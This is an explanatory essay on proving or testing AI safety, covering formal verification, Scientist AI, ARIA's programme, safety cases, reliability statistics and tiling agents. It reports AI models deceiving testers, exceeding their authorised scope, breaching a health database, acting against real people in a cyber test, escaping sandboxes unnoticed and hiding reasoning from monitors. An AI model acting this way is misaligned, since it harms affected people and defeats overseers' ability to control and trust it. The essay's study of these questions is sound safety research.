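An attacker who can't get past the verifier may attack the hardware it runs on. Attacks that exploit the physical properties of chips have already broken some formally verified systems. In their 2023 paper *Provably Safe Systems*, the physicist Max Tegmark and Omohundro therefore proposed that sensors, memory and processors also come with proofs, grounded in physics, that they meet their specifications and reveal any tampering. Engineers would build larger systems from these parts, and the proofs for those systems would rely on the proofs for the parts. This might produce AI chips that work only in one place or for a limited time, or that can be shut off remotely.

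Tegmark and Omohundro also want verified software to replace neural networks where it can, which does constrain the AI's inner workings. Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a toy case involving a black box that had learned to add. An automated tool studied it and wrote a Python program that did the same, and the researchers then proved the program correct for all numbers, not just those in the training data. The proof covers the program, so the guarantee applies only if the program replaces the black box. Omohundro doubts that anyone can directly verify networks as large as today's language models, and relies on gatekeepers for those.

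Dalrymple and colleagues present these products as easier targets than a general guarantee of safety, because a kill switch needs only a simple specification. The products would give people firmer control over an AI without improving its goals. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critic of the proposal noted that a hostile AI could still build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden. Omohundro agreed that this problem was "potentially huge" and said that the long-term designs he had in mind required all AIs to operate under a single proven infrastructure.

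### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a neural network pioneer and co-author of the 2024 paper, also wants to put a guard between AI systems and the world. His guard would itself be a trained predictor, so he does have to constrain how builders make it. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop it under the name Scientist AI. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues trace agency to a system's intelligence, its goal-directedness and the range of things it can do. LawZero hopes to build a highly intelligent system with as little of the other two as possible.

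The core of the design is a Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true. Before training, software would sort the text into established facts and records of what people have said. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a forecast that global temperatures will rise by at least 1.5°C by 2035. The dataset would record who made the forecast and in what context, and the Predictor would estimate whether it was true. Someone's wish to stay alive would also be recorded as a fact about that person, which the Predictor should explain but not adopt as its own goal. Training must never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers, so that it does not learn to favor answers that steer events.

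Unlike the verifier, a guardrail built on the Predictor would estimate how much 3 units of insulin would raise the risk of dangerously low glucose, compared with doing nothing, and would block the dose if the increase passed a threshold. The dose would come without a proof, so the patient's safety would depend on honest estimates.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) proves a theorem about when to expect such honesty. Under certain assumptions, training has only a small probability of producing a Predictor that is dangerous even behind its guardrail. Such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Few possible Predictors do that, and nothing in the training directly favours them.

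If some harm required a Predictor to understate the risk on 50 separate questions, and a random Predictor had an even chance of understating each one, only about one in a quadrillion would understate them all. But this calculation treats the 50 errors as independent. If a single flaw could cause all of them, the danger would be as likely as that flaw. The theorem does not depend on the assumptions in this example, but it does assume that dangerous Predictors are rare and that training does not accidentally favor them. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are rare, but the theorem does not prove it.

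The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power, or people who misuse an honest Predictor. It also measures harm by what the data would lead an ideal reasoner to expect, which may differ from what happens. The paper states requirements for sorting text into facts and claims but provides no finished algorithm. Like Hoare's result about division, this is a sufficiency theorem.

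LawZero has substantial funding but few results so far. The governments of Canada and Germany have given it 300 million Canadian dollars, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA was donating computing resources to train and evaluate parts of the system. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) reported in November that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail that screens the actions of other companies' models.

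### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objected that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that no machine in use today comes with a proof about what it will do in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, which ruled out certain bugs but not a short circuit or a failed landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so even perfect software would leave most of it.

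Ammann replied that a world model has to be sound but need not be exact. A model is sound if it allows for everything that can really happen. In the pump's model, a unit of insulin can lower a patient's glucose by anywhere from 1 to 3, and the proof covers that whole range.

This reply is correct, but the guarantee is useful only if the range is narrow enough. Suppose glucose could fall by as much as 7 per unit in some patients. A sound model would have to include them, so the lowest possible level after one unit would be 12 − 1 − 7 − 1, or 3. The verifier would then reject every dose of one unit or more, and the guarantee would be true but useless. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the group drafted the 2024 paper, does not believe anyone can build sound models tight enough to be useful for the problems that matter.

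Even a good model carries a risk that accumulates over time. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a model has probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that is provably safe for n steps will stay safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A pump that made six decisions a day would make 2,190 in a year. If the model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong each time, the guaranteed probability of a year without a violation would be only about 80%. Yudkowsky turned to proof to avoid this kind of accumulation, but errors in the world model reintroduce it. Unlike corrupted goals, however, these errors lead to failed predictions. A monitor that compared the patient's glucose with the model's predictions could detect the mismatch and switch to a backup, if the mismatch appeared early enough.

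Dickson also doubted that anyone could collect the initial data a precise model would need. When Google researchers mapped one millionth of a human brain in 2024, the data took up 1.4 petabytes. Ammann answered that only exact predictions need complete data, and the pump works even though its reading may be off by 1. Her answer holds where small errors stay small. She accepts that the method suits fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not chatbots.

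The sharpest disagreement is about DNA. Dickson argued that predicting whether a new virus would harm people could require simulating a human body, with some 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 the leading simulation of a single, very simple cell covered 20 minutes. Ammann thought it would be enough to check whether any of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell by interacting with proteins on the cell's surface. Such a test would also block some useful gene therapies, and it would not obviously catch a danger Dickson had already mentioned, that someone might insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA. Hatfield-Dodds said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the modelling would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

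Omohundro responded by proposing a weaker proof. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the synthesis machine makes nothing else. An engineer might well be able to prove that, but the board would have to judge which sequences are safe, since the proof wouldn't show this.

A commenter on Dickson's critique raised a related problem that applies even to pure software. A programmer can prove that a program resists attack, because the proof concerns only that program's behaviour. To prove that the program will never harm another system, the programmer must know that system's weaknesses, including those nobody has found yet. An AI whose outputs affect the whole internet would need a world model that includes the bugs in everyone else's software.

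Part of the disagreement was about what "guarantee" means. Dickson thought the programme's supporters were aiming for a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that a specification can permit a small probability of harm, and the 2024 paper does allow for this. Hatfield-Dodds raised a more serious objection, that supporters use closed, well-understood fields to argue that the method is feasible, but argue that it is necessary because of powerful general AI. Ammann replied that many narrow applications could together protect much of what a dangerous AI might attack. That would make the world safer, but it wouldn't guarantee anything about a general-purpose AI.

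### Does the proof describe this machine?

Dickson's objection about hardware applies even if the model is perfect. A buyer who receives a proof about a DNA synthesiser has no simple way to check that it describes the actual machine, down to the wiring, with no defects or secret backdoor. Checking is even harder for users of a chatbot, because it runs on a machine somewhere else. Dickson concluded that such proofs would require intensive and continuous inspections, which AI companies would be unlikely to accept.

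Ammann suggested using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system, along with tamper-resistant hardware. She agreed that the hardware would have to be trustworthy. Tegmark and Omohundro's proven components are meant to meet that condition, but they were still a research goal when Dickson wrote. Ammann's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), still lists among its open challenges how to convince an outside party that a proof applies to the system in question.

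### What ARIA dropped, kept and changed

Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, had already set out to provide one through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. ARIA originally planned to build a gatekeeper and give AI the quantitative safety guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. One group of teams would develop a language and platform for models and proofs, another would train AI to use them, and a third would apply the results to real systems.

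In late 2025, ARIA cancelled its planned machine-learning team and moved the team's £18 million to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the leading companies' models had improved faster than he had expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills. ARIA then cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids, but let the first round finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the projects were supposed to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat interface, on the assumption that companies might not release high-risk models openly. ARIA concluded that this assumption had proved wrong.

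Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple, who stayed on as an adviser. In her thesis of May 2026, she judges that an international consensus on gatekeepers is now less likely to come in time, and she makes cybersecurity the first area of application. The programme is building an open-source toolkit that lets many AI agents write software and proofs in parallel while people concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions. In a funding call that closed in July, it invited some teams to verify security-critical components and others to attack them. The team on one earlier project has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and has built a library of mathematical models of those chains. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

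These changes partly support both sides' predictions. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but expected little help with models and specifications before it was too late, and under ARIA's new plan people still check those by hand. The supporters were right that AI would soon make proofs much easier to produce. But the original gatekeeper was meant to stand between a powerful AI and the world, while the new toolkit mainly uses such AI to work on software that attackers can't break. An unfriendly AI would find fewer systems to exploit, but its other actions would go unchecked.

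## The case for testing and accumulated evidence instead of proof

The companies that build the most capable AI have neither a theory of Friendliness nor a verifier that can check everything a general-purpose AI does. They train a model, test it, release it if the results are good enough, and try to fix whatever goes wrong after that. In 2010, well before such models existed, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued for building AI first and developing the theory later, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*.

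### Learning about minds by building them

The Singularity Institute had helped to fund Goertzel's AGI project, OpenCog, and he had once held the title of director of research there. He used the name "Scary Idea" for the institute's claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably wipe out humanity. He had never found a clear written argument for this claim, so he assembled one from what people around the institute had told him. In his reconstruction, most possible minds would not care about humans. Human values are complex and fragile, so a rough copy of them might soon drift into something with no respect for people. An AGI above a certain level could improve itself too fast for anyone to stop it, and unless it had started from a provably Friendly design, the result would probably be fatal. Goertzel found the claim about possible minds reasonably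 plausible and doubted the rest.

He also doubted that anyone could supply the proof. A proof about a physical computer depends on the laws of physics, which scientists revise from time to time. Nobody knows how to turn "safety" or "Friendliness" into a goal precise enough for a theorem. And he strongly suspected that any highly intelligent system running on a realistic amount of computing power would be unpredictable to some degree. (His own GOLEM design might be provable, he thought, but it was far too wasteful to build.)

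Yudkowsky had already accepted the point about physics. Goertzel's suspicion about unpredictability was based on neuroscience and his own design work, not on a proof. It also doesn't rule out theorems about what an AI tries to do. The difficulty of stating the goal is more serious, because those theorems also require a precise goal.

Goertzel's alternative was to build early AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers and robot maids, and to study their ethics along with their thinking. A theory would come from these experiments. Humanity would then decide whether to go further, to pause, or to build an "AGI Nanny" that watched over dangerous technologies. He thought waiting would also do harm, because people were dying every day of diseases that AGI might help to cure.

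The plan works only if there is enough time to learn from the early systems. Goertzel thought explosive self-improvement very unlikely before an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress up to that point to be fairly gradual. Sixteen years later, companies build general-purpose systems and study how they behave, much as he proposed, but the solid theory has not followed. "Alignment is not solved," according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December report from the AI Security Institute, a British government research body that tests new models before their release.

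### Teaching values and correcting them

Goertzel thought that people know their values mostly through practice and empathy, and only partly as rules they could write down. He concluded that an AGI would learn these values best by dealing with people in real life, though he admitted that this process is poorly suited to guarantees. He also considered human values fairly robust. Because they have changed over time and already take many forms, he thought an imperfect copy need not be a disaster.

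Later critics of the institute also argued that if designers prove an AI will keep its goal forever, they have to choose the right goal at the first attempt, because the AI would keep a mistaken goal too. A smile-maximising AI whose goals could be revised might learn that people usually smile because they are happy, and its teachers could add that a forced smile doesn't count.

This is a good argument against fixing a list of values in advance, but Yudkowsky's own candidate goal was not such a list. Even the teachable AI needs a fixed willingness to treat correction as a reason to change. If it lost this willingness, or learned to say whatever ended the lesson, its teachers could no longer correct it. This willingness may be much easier to instil than the whole of human values, which is the main attraction of the approach. But instilling it is close to Yudkowsky's open problem about the shutdown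 button.

### Specifications in prose

OpenAI sets out the behaviour it wants in the Model Spec, a document written in ordinary English. In March, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) called it a "formal framework for model behavior", though it is formal only in the sense of being official. In October the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents these values as guidance for situations that a model's instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on.

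Nobody can check a model against this the way Hoare checked his division program. Two careful readers may disagree about whether an answer showed care, and a tester can only collect a sample of answers and have people or another model judge them. Worked examples could narrow the disagreement, but Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that many of the new examples give little help with difficult cases because their answers are obvious for several reasons at once. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI concedes its present models don't fully live up to the new text.

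A specification written in prose is easy to correct. In a single update to its specification, OpenAI added guidance on how to weigh context and removed much of its advice on style. If the company had proved its models correct against the earlier version, it would have needed new proofs for whatever it changed.

### How to build a safety case

Developers gather evidence through behavioural tests, in which they put a model into a situation and record what it does. Some researchers also inspect the model's internal activity for signs of deception or of goals that its behaviour doesn't reveal. In a staged release, a company starts with few users or few permissions for the model, and adds more if nothing goes wrong. This can expose problems that testers didn't think of, though real users then bear some of the risk.

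A *safety case* combines such evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) works through the example of a hypothetical AI agent that works inside an AI company and could steal sensitive information. The argument is that the company's controls, such as a monitor that reviews the agent's work, would stop the agent even if it tried.

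The main evidence is a control evaluation. A red team, whose job is to play the attacker, deliberately designs models that try to steal data in a stand-in for the company's real systems. The company records how often they succeed. Three further claims connect that record to the conclusion:

1. The red team's models were as good at stealing data as the real agent could be.
2. The controls work at least as well in real use as they did in the evaluation.
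3. The company was cautious when it turned the results into a probability of theft in real use.

Suppose the red team makes 1,000 attempts and the monitor stops every one. A monitor that missed 0.3% of attempts would have only about a 5% chance of such a perfect record, so the company can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 0.3%. If the agent would make no more than ten attempts a year, the chance of a theft within the year is then at most about 3%. Somebody still has to decide whether that risk is acceptable. If the agent might make 1,000 attempts, the chance of theft at the same miss rate could be as high as 95%.

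The case is laid out in steps, like a proof, but people have to judge whether the evidence supports each step. The layout helps because a critic who suspects that the red team was less skilful than the agent knows which claim to attack. If that claim fails, the 1,000 stopped attempts are weak evidence. The conclusion also covers only one kind of harm in one workplace, so an agent could satisfy it completely without being Friendly.

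### What testing has caught and missed

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due out in October and designed to do more complex tasks without human help. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some respects, such as laziness, but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it told users about its work. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model also showed more deception than its predecessor in internal tests and did not always disclose its actions accurately, according to a summary in Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions.

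Here the method worked as its defenders say it should. Testers found an important fault, and a company gave up a planned product because of it. The testers found it without a theory of deception, by comparing the model with an earlier one and holding it to a standard. But the case doesn't show how many faults the same tests miss. The Milwaukee Sun also mentions several experimental systems that breached safeguards, including an OpenAI model that got into the database of Australia's health system. And a decision about release can't prevent harm that a model does during development or testing.

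Much of the evidence comes from reading what models write while they work out what to do, and AISI's December results suggest that this source is weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving agent are getting weaker, some faster than the team had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best model tested before it could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a given subject out of their written reasoning when testers tell them to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do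 this in ordinary use.

In another experiment, researchers had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to take part in 64% of its runs. When it tried to get out of the most weakly protected sandbox, it succeeded without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, against less than 15% for earlier models. If the refusals were spread evenly across the sandboxes, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs in that one. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complicated actions. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the danger from the released product, but it does show how quickly a safety case can go out of date. A company that had measured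 its monitor against the earlier models would have expected it to miss fewer than 15% of such attempts, but it missed 45% of the new model's.

### Three billion hours without a failure

The oldest objection to relying on tests comes from engineers who certify aircraft. Civil airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that this is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a system that only just met the requirement would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure within 30 years.

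To see what it would take to demonstrate that rate, suppose that a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is then e^(−λt). At a rate of one in a billion, this chance is still 37% after a billion hours, and drops to 5% only when

t = ln 20 ÷ 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours.

An engineer who wants 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below one per billion hours therefore has to see about three billion hours of operation without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years for one machine. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, another 1993 paper, by Butler and Finelli, applies the same exponential model to a requirement ten times as strict, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a 10-hour flight. At that rate, one machine would take an average of 1.14 million years to fail, and 10,000 machines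 running side by side would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

Testing in stages, with repairs along the way, brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the record of a command and control system whose programmers had fixed faults as they appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find the frequent faults early, and the rarer ones remain. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

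A good track record doesn't provide enough assurance either. Suppose a developer's methods have produced ten safe systems out of ten, and nobody had any prior opinion about the methods. Littlewood and Strigini give the expected chance that the next system will also be safe as (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) after n successes, or 11 in 12 here. That leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next system is unsafe. The formula also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, which is hard to defend when each generation of AI models is more capable than the last.

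AI has one advantage over avionics, which is that a company can run a great many copies of a model at once. Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of a system. A million copies of an AI model would complete three billion hours of testing in about four months. But somebody would have to recognise every failure, which is difficult when the specification is a page of prose about care. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their own earlier paper and accepted that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. The limit then becomes how far anyone can trust the test equipment and the method for deciding which answers are correct.

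Running more copies of an AI only shows how it behaves under the test conditions. Test results predict reliability only if the test cases are representative of real use, and in 1993 engineers had no method for predicting from one environment how reliable a program would be in another. Yudkowsky makes this point about an AI that gains new abilities or powers, comparing it to drawing from a different barrel. Unlike flight software, an AI may also react to the test itself. AISI found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them, 凤凰网 reported.

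### Noticing failures and repairing them

Defenders of testing can reply that hardly anything people use has met the airliner's standard of one failure in a billion hours, and that most things don't have to. That standard makes sense when a single failure kills everyone on board. If people can notice and correct a failure, a much higher rate may be tolerable and take much less testing to demonstrate.

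Suppose an agent does something harmful once in 10,000 hours, and its overseers stop or undo 99 of every 100 such acts. Lasting harm then occurs once in a million hours. To support the agent's failure rate at 95% confidence, a company needs about 30,000 hours without a failure, which 100 copies of the agent would complete in under two weeks. To support the overseers' 99% success rate, it needs them to catch about 300 failures in a row, which a red team could stage if necessary. An ordinary company could run both tests. Reducing lasting harm to once in a billion hours through better oversight alone would be much harder to verify. The overseers could miss only one failure in 100,000, and they would have to catch about 300,000 in a row to show it.

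Whether one failure in a million hours is acceptable depends on what the failures are and how many copies are running. A million copies running at once would average one unrepaired failure every hour. A company could tolerate that if the typical failure was a spoiled spreadsheet, but not if it was an agent copying itself to a computer outside the company's control. Littlewood and Strigini thought regulators might reasonably set looser requirements for some systems early in their working life. They wanted this to be an open political decision about acceptable risk, not one that engineers disguised by claiming more than the technical evidence could prove.

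AISI has had to notice and repair a failure in its own testing. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. The testers had given the agents internet access so that they would have a real attacker's tools. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened the controls on internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designed them. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These repairs came after the agents had acted and changed only the agents' surroundings, so the agents may be as inclined to act this way as they were before.

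Littlewood and Strigini warned that a bad fix can make a program less reliable, with no limit on how much less. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the program for a long time without seeing a failure. For an AI, retraining meant to remove a bad behavior might instead teach the model to hide it, and overseers would see the same improvement either way, at least for a while.

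So the reply is sound for failures that people can see and survive. It doesn't help with an AI that hides its failures or prevents people from correcting it, and developers would still have to show that such failures are very rare. Relying on testing therefore also limits how a developer can build the AI. Littlewood and Strigini urged engineers to prefer designs that make evidence easier to collect, and to plan for both statistical tests and formal proof from the start. For today's models, that could mean having them reason in writing that overseers can read, even if they would be faster or cleverer otherwise.

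## What theorems about self-modification require of a design

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published a design for a machine that changes its own code only after it has proved that the change will help. His work is a good place to look for a theory that dictates a design, because he presented the theorem and the machine together.

### A machine that proves before it rewrites

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formal system can contain statements about itself. A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One interacts with the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other searches for a proof of a *target theorem*, which states that running a particular piece of new code at a given moment will bring more utility than keeping the present code. When the searcher finds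 a proof, the machine runs the new code, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

The searcher needs something to reason from, so the designers have to supply axioms that describe:

- how the hardware changes from one step to the next;
- what counts as reward, and what each computation and action costs;
- how the environment may respond, at least as a set of possible probability distributions;
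- the usual rules of arithmetic, probability and the handling of symbols;
- the machine's own initial code;
- the utility function.

Suppose the machine's first learning algorithm begins with a very long set-up phase that yields no reward, in an environment where pressing a lever always yields one. With suitable axioms, a short proof shows that breaking off the set-up to press the lever has higher utility than continuing it. The machine only has to prove which utility is higher, without calculating either exactly.

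Schmidhuber's main theorem is that a rewrite passes this test only if it beats everything the searcher could expect to find by waiting. Suppose the present code would earn 40 if it never changed, an available rewrite would earn 60, and a little more searching would find one worth 95, even allowing for the delay. The first rewrite fails the test because "leaving the present code alone" includes continuing the search, and is therefore worth 95.

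This is a sufficiency theorem about one design, and it depends on the axioms. Schmidhuber assumes that they are consistent, but they also have to be true. A consistent set of axioms could be wrong about the lever, and the machine would then find a valid proof for a harmful rewrite. The theorem also constrains only the initial design. If the machine can prove that it would earn more without its proof searcher, it will delete the searcher, and the theorem does not constrain the remaining code.

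Schmidhuber accepted that the machine must pass up any rewrite it can't prove is an improvement. This could rule out more than unusual rewrites, because most rewrites worth making would leave the machine able to rewrite itself again. Their value therefore depends on what the new searcher will later prove and whether those proofs are reliable. As Schmidhuber wrote, a proof of the target theorem automatically covers all the later rewrites that follow from the first, but the machine still has to find that proof.

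### The Löbian obstacle

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) reduces this difficulty to a simple case. An agent takes an action only if a theory T proves the action safe. Otherwise it does nothing, which counts as safe. This agent, the parent, considers building a child that thinks faster but follows the same rule with the same T.

The parent acts only on proofs in T, so to build the child it needs a proof in T that whatever the child does will be safe. The child will do only what T proves safe, so its actions will be safe if whatever T proves is true. The parent therefore needs T to prove, for every action b that the child might take, "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe".

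In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a theory like T can prove "if the theory proves that b is safe, then b is safe" only if it also proves that b is safe.

1. Gödel's method for making sentences refer to themselves yields a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ".
2. If T proved L, it would prove "if T proves L, then φ". T can also confirm any proof it contains, so it would prove "T proves L", and therefore φ. T can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
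3. Joined to the supposition, this gives "if T proves L, then φ".
4. That sentence is equivalent to L, so T has proved L. It can confirm that it has, and φ follows.

Now let φ be "opening the dam is safe". The four steps produce a proof of φ that contains no fact about the dam, the river or the people downstream. The Löbian obstacle is that if T proved, for every action, "if T proves this action is safe, then it is safe", T would also prove every action safe, including the disastrous ones.

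The parent could avoid this problem by proving in advance that each of the child's possible actions is safe. But then it would have to work out the child's plans for itself, which would leave little point in building a cleverer child. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff held that a satisfactory account must let the parent approve a child whose actions it can't predict. They called this the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

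Löb's theorem is the closest thing this field has to a necessity theorem, meaning one that shows what every design must have. No consistent agent, whatever its hardware or programming language, can act only on what a formal theory T proves and also approve its successors by a general argument in T that whatever T proves is true. This rules out the most obvious design, but designers can choose which part of it to give up.

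The setting is also narrow. In the discussion of the draft, Yudkowsky conceded that its logic is a poor fit for almost any environment outside a computer chip. One critic thought there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a future AI, so work on any single one would almost certainly be wasted. Yudkowsky answered that a first formal model is useful because people can then state exactly what it fails to do. That is a fair defence of the research, but it leaves open the possibility that the model has little in common with any machine people eventually build.

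### Theories of falling strength

One way around the obstacle is to give the child a weaker theory than its parent's. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. T₁ is T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, and T₂ is T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because each theory includes such an assumption only about the theories below it.

Suppose three generations of agents run the dam.

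1. The grandparent uses T₂ and considers building a child that uses T₁. The child will open a gate or build a successor only if T₁ proves it safe. T₂ contains the assumption that T₁'s proofs are true, so the grandparent can prove that the child is safe.
2. The child uses T₁ and approves a grandchild that uses T₀, by the same argument one level down.
3. The grandchild uses T₀. It can still open a gate when T₀ proves that this is safe. But it has no assumption that vouches for any theory, so it can't approve a successor on general grounds, even an exact copy of itself.

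A line of agents that starts with Tₙ can therefore make only n handovers of this kind. A million rewrites would need T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, and the designers would have to choose the number before they started the first agent. They could instead begin with a theory that justifies trust in every Tₙ at once, but this only postpones the choice, because the first agent must then pick an n for its child. It can pick any n, however large, but that n limits the handovers that follow. Each generation can also prove less than the one before, even though the rewrites are meant to make the agents more intelligent.

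### One proof for every level

Benja Fallenstein found a way for every generation to run the same code. The method, *parametric polymorphism*, replaces the fixed number n with a symbol κ that stands for an unspecified whole number. T[κ] is arithmetic plus the assumption that, if κ is above 0, whatever T[κ − 1] proves is true. An agent takes an action only if T[κ] proves that the action is safe for the next κ steps.

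A parent can now approve a child that follows exactly the same rule.

1. Building the child takes one step, which the parent proves safe directly.
2. The child will act only on a proof in T[κ] that its action is safe for κ steps. This proof can't depend on which number κ is, so it still works with κ − 1 written in place of κ. T[κ − 1] therefore proves that the child's action is safe for κ − 1 steps.
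3. By the added assumption, what T[κ − 1] proves is true, so the child's action really is safe for κ − 1 steps.
4. With the parent's own step, that makes κ steps, which is what the rule requires.

The countdown is still there, but it is now in the proof rather than in the agents, and it does no harm there because the argument works for any starting number. A person who accepts all the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on can make κ as large as they like and conclude that the line of agents will never do anything unsafe. None of the agents can prove this. Each can prove only that it is safe for κ steps, and it can't tell how large κ is.

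An agent *tiles* when its decision rule approves successors that use the same rule, those successors approve successors of their own with that rule, and so on. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) reports that some proof-based agents tile if they can prove that their environment has a few convenient properties. He also shows that causal graphs (diagrams of what influences what) with a certain structure have those properties. These theorems give sufficient conditions for tiling, but they don't establish whether the real world meets them.

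### The obstacle in a working proof assistant

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) first implemented part of this in software, in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*. They used HOL4, a *proof assistant*, which is a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks them. Its logic is higher-order logic, or HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar worked with a copy of this logic defined inside itself. They used the "outer" HOL to prove things about the "inner" copy, and they wanted the outer HOL to accept any claim the inner HOL could prove.

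By another of Gödel's theorems, HOL can't prove even its own consistency, so this ability requires an extra assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar assumed that there is a collection large enough to hold a complete model of inner HOL. They tried to keep this assumption as close as possible to one that set theorists have long studied, the existence of a *strongly inaccessible cardinal*, an infinity so large that the usual axioms can't prove it exists.

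The first part of the argument is a theorem from earlier work by Kumar and others, that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL. This isn't enough by itself, because a model could interpret symbols differently from outer HOL, where "Suc x", for example, means the number after x. So Fallenstein and Kumar built a particular model, together with a program that takes an expression such as "Suc x" and produces a proof that it means the same thing in the model as in outer HOL. The program works upward from the smallest parts of the expression. It covers almost everything that a user can define, but it can't copy into the model the collection that the model is made of, and it doesn't support axioms that users add, since those might be false.

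The extra assumption is available only in outer HOL, so this allows only one handover, like the one from T₁ to T₀. To allow repeated handovers, Fallenstein and Kumar assumed an endless hierarchy of such infinities and implemented *model polymorphism*, which is related to the κ method. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the work ran into difficulties that nobody had foreseen from the theory. The worst came from a feature of HOL that lets one symbol apply to many types of object, such as lists of numbers and lists of words.

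So existing software can carry out the reasoning step that the obstacle threatened to block, but only under a stronger assumption. The software contained no agent, and MIRI described toy agents that reason this way as the next goal. If a developer used the method, the part of the AI that approves rewrites would have to justify them with proofs in a logic like HOL's. The rest of the AI could take any form that such proofs could describe.

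### Would a simpler condition do?

Steinhardt, who had questioned MIRI's strategy at the October 2013 meeting, also doubted that the obstacle mattered in practice. In an online exchange, he described a program with a replaceable part that chooses its actions. Checking every possible replacement would be hopeless, but the AI picks the replacement, so it can pick one that is easy to check. It could sort the states of the world into a few groups and list every move between groups that the new part might cause.

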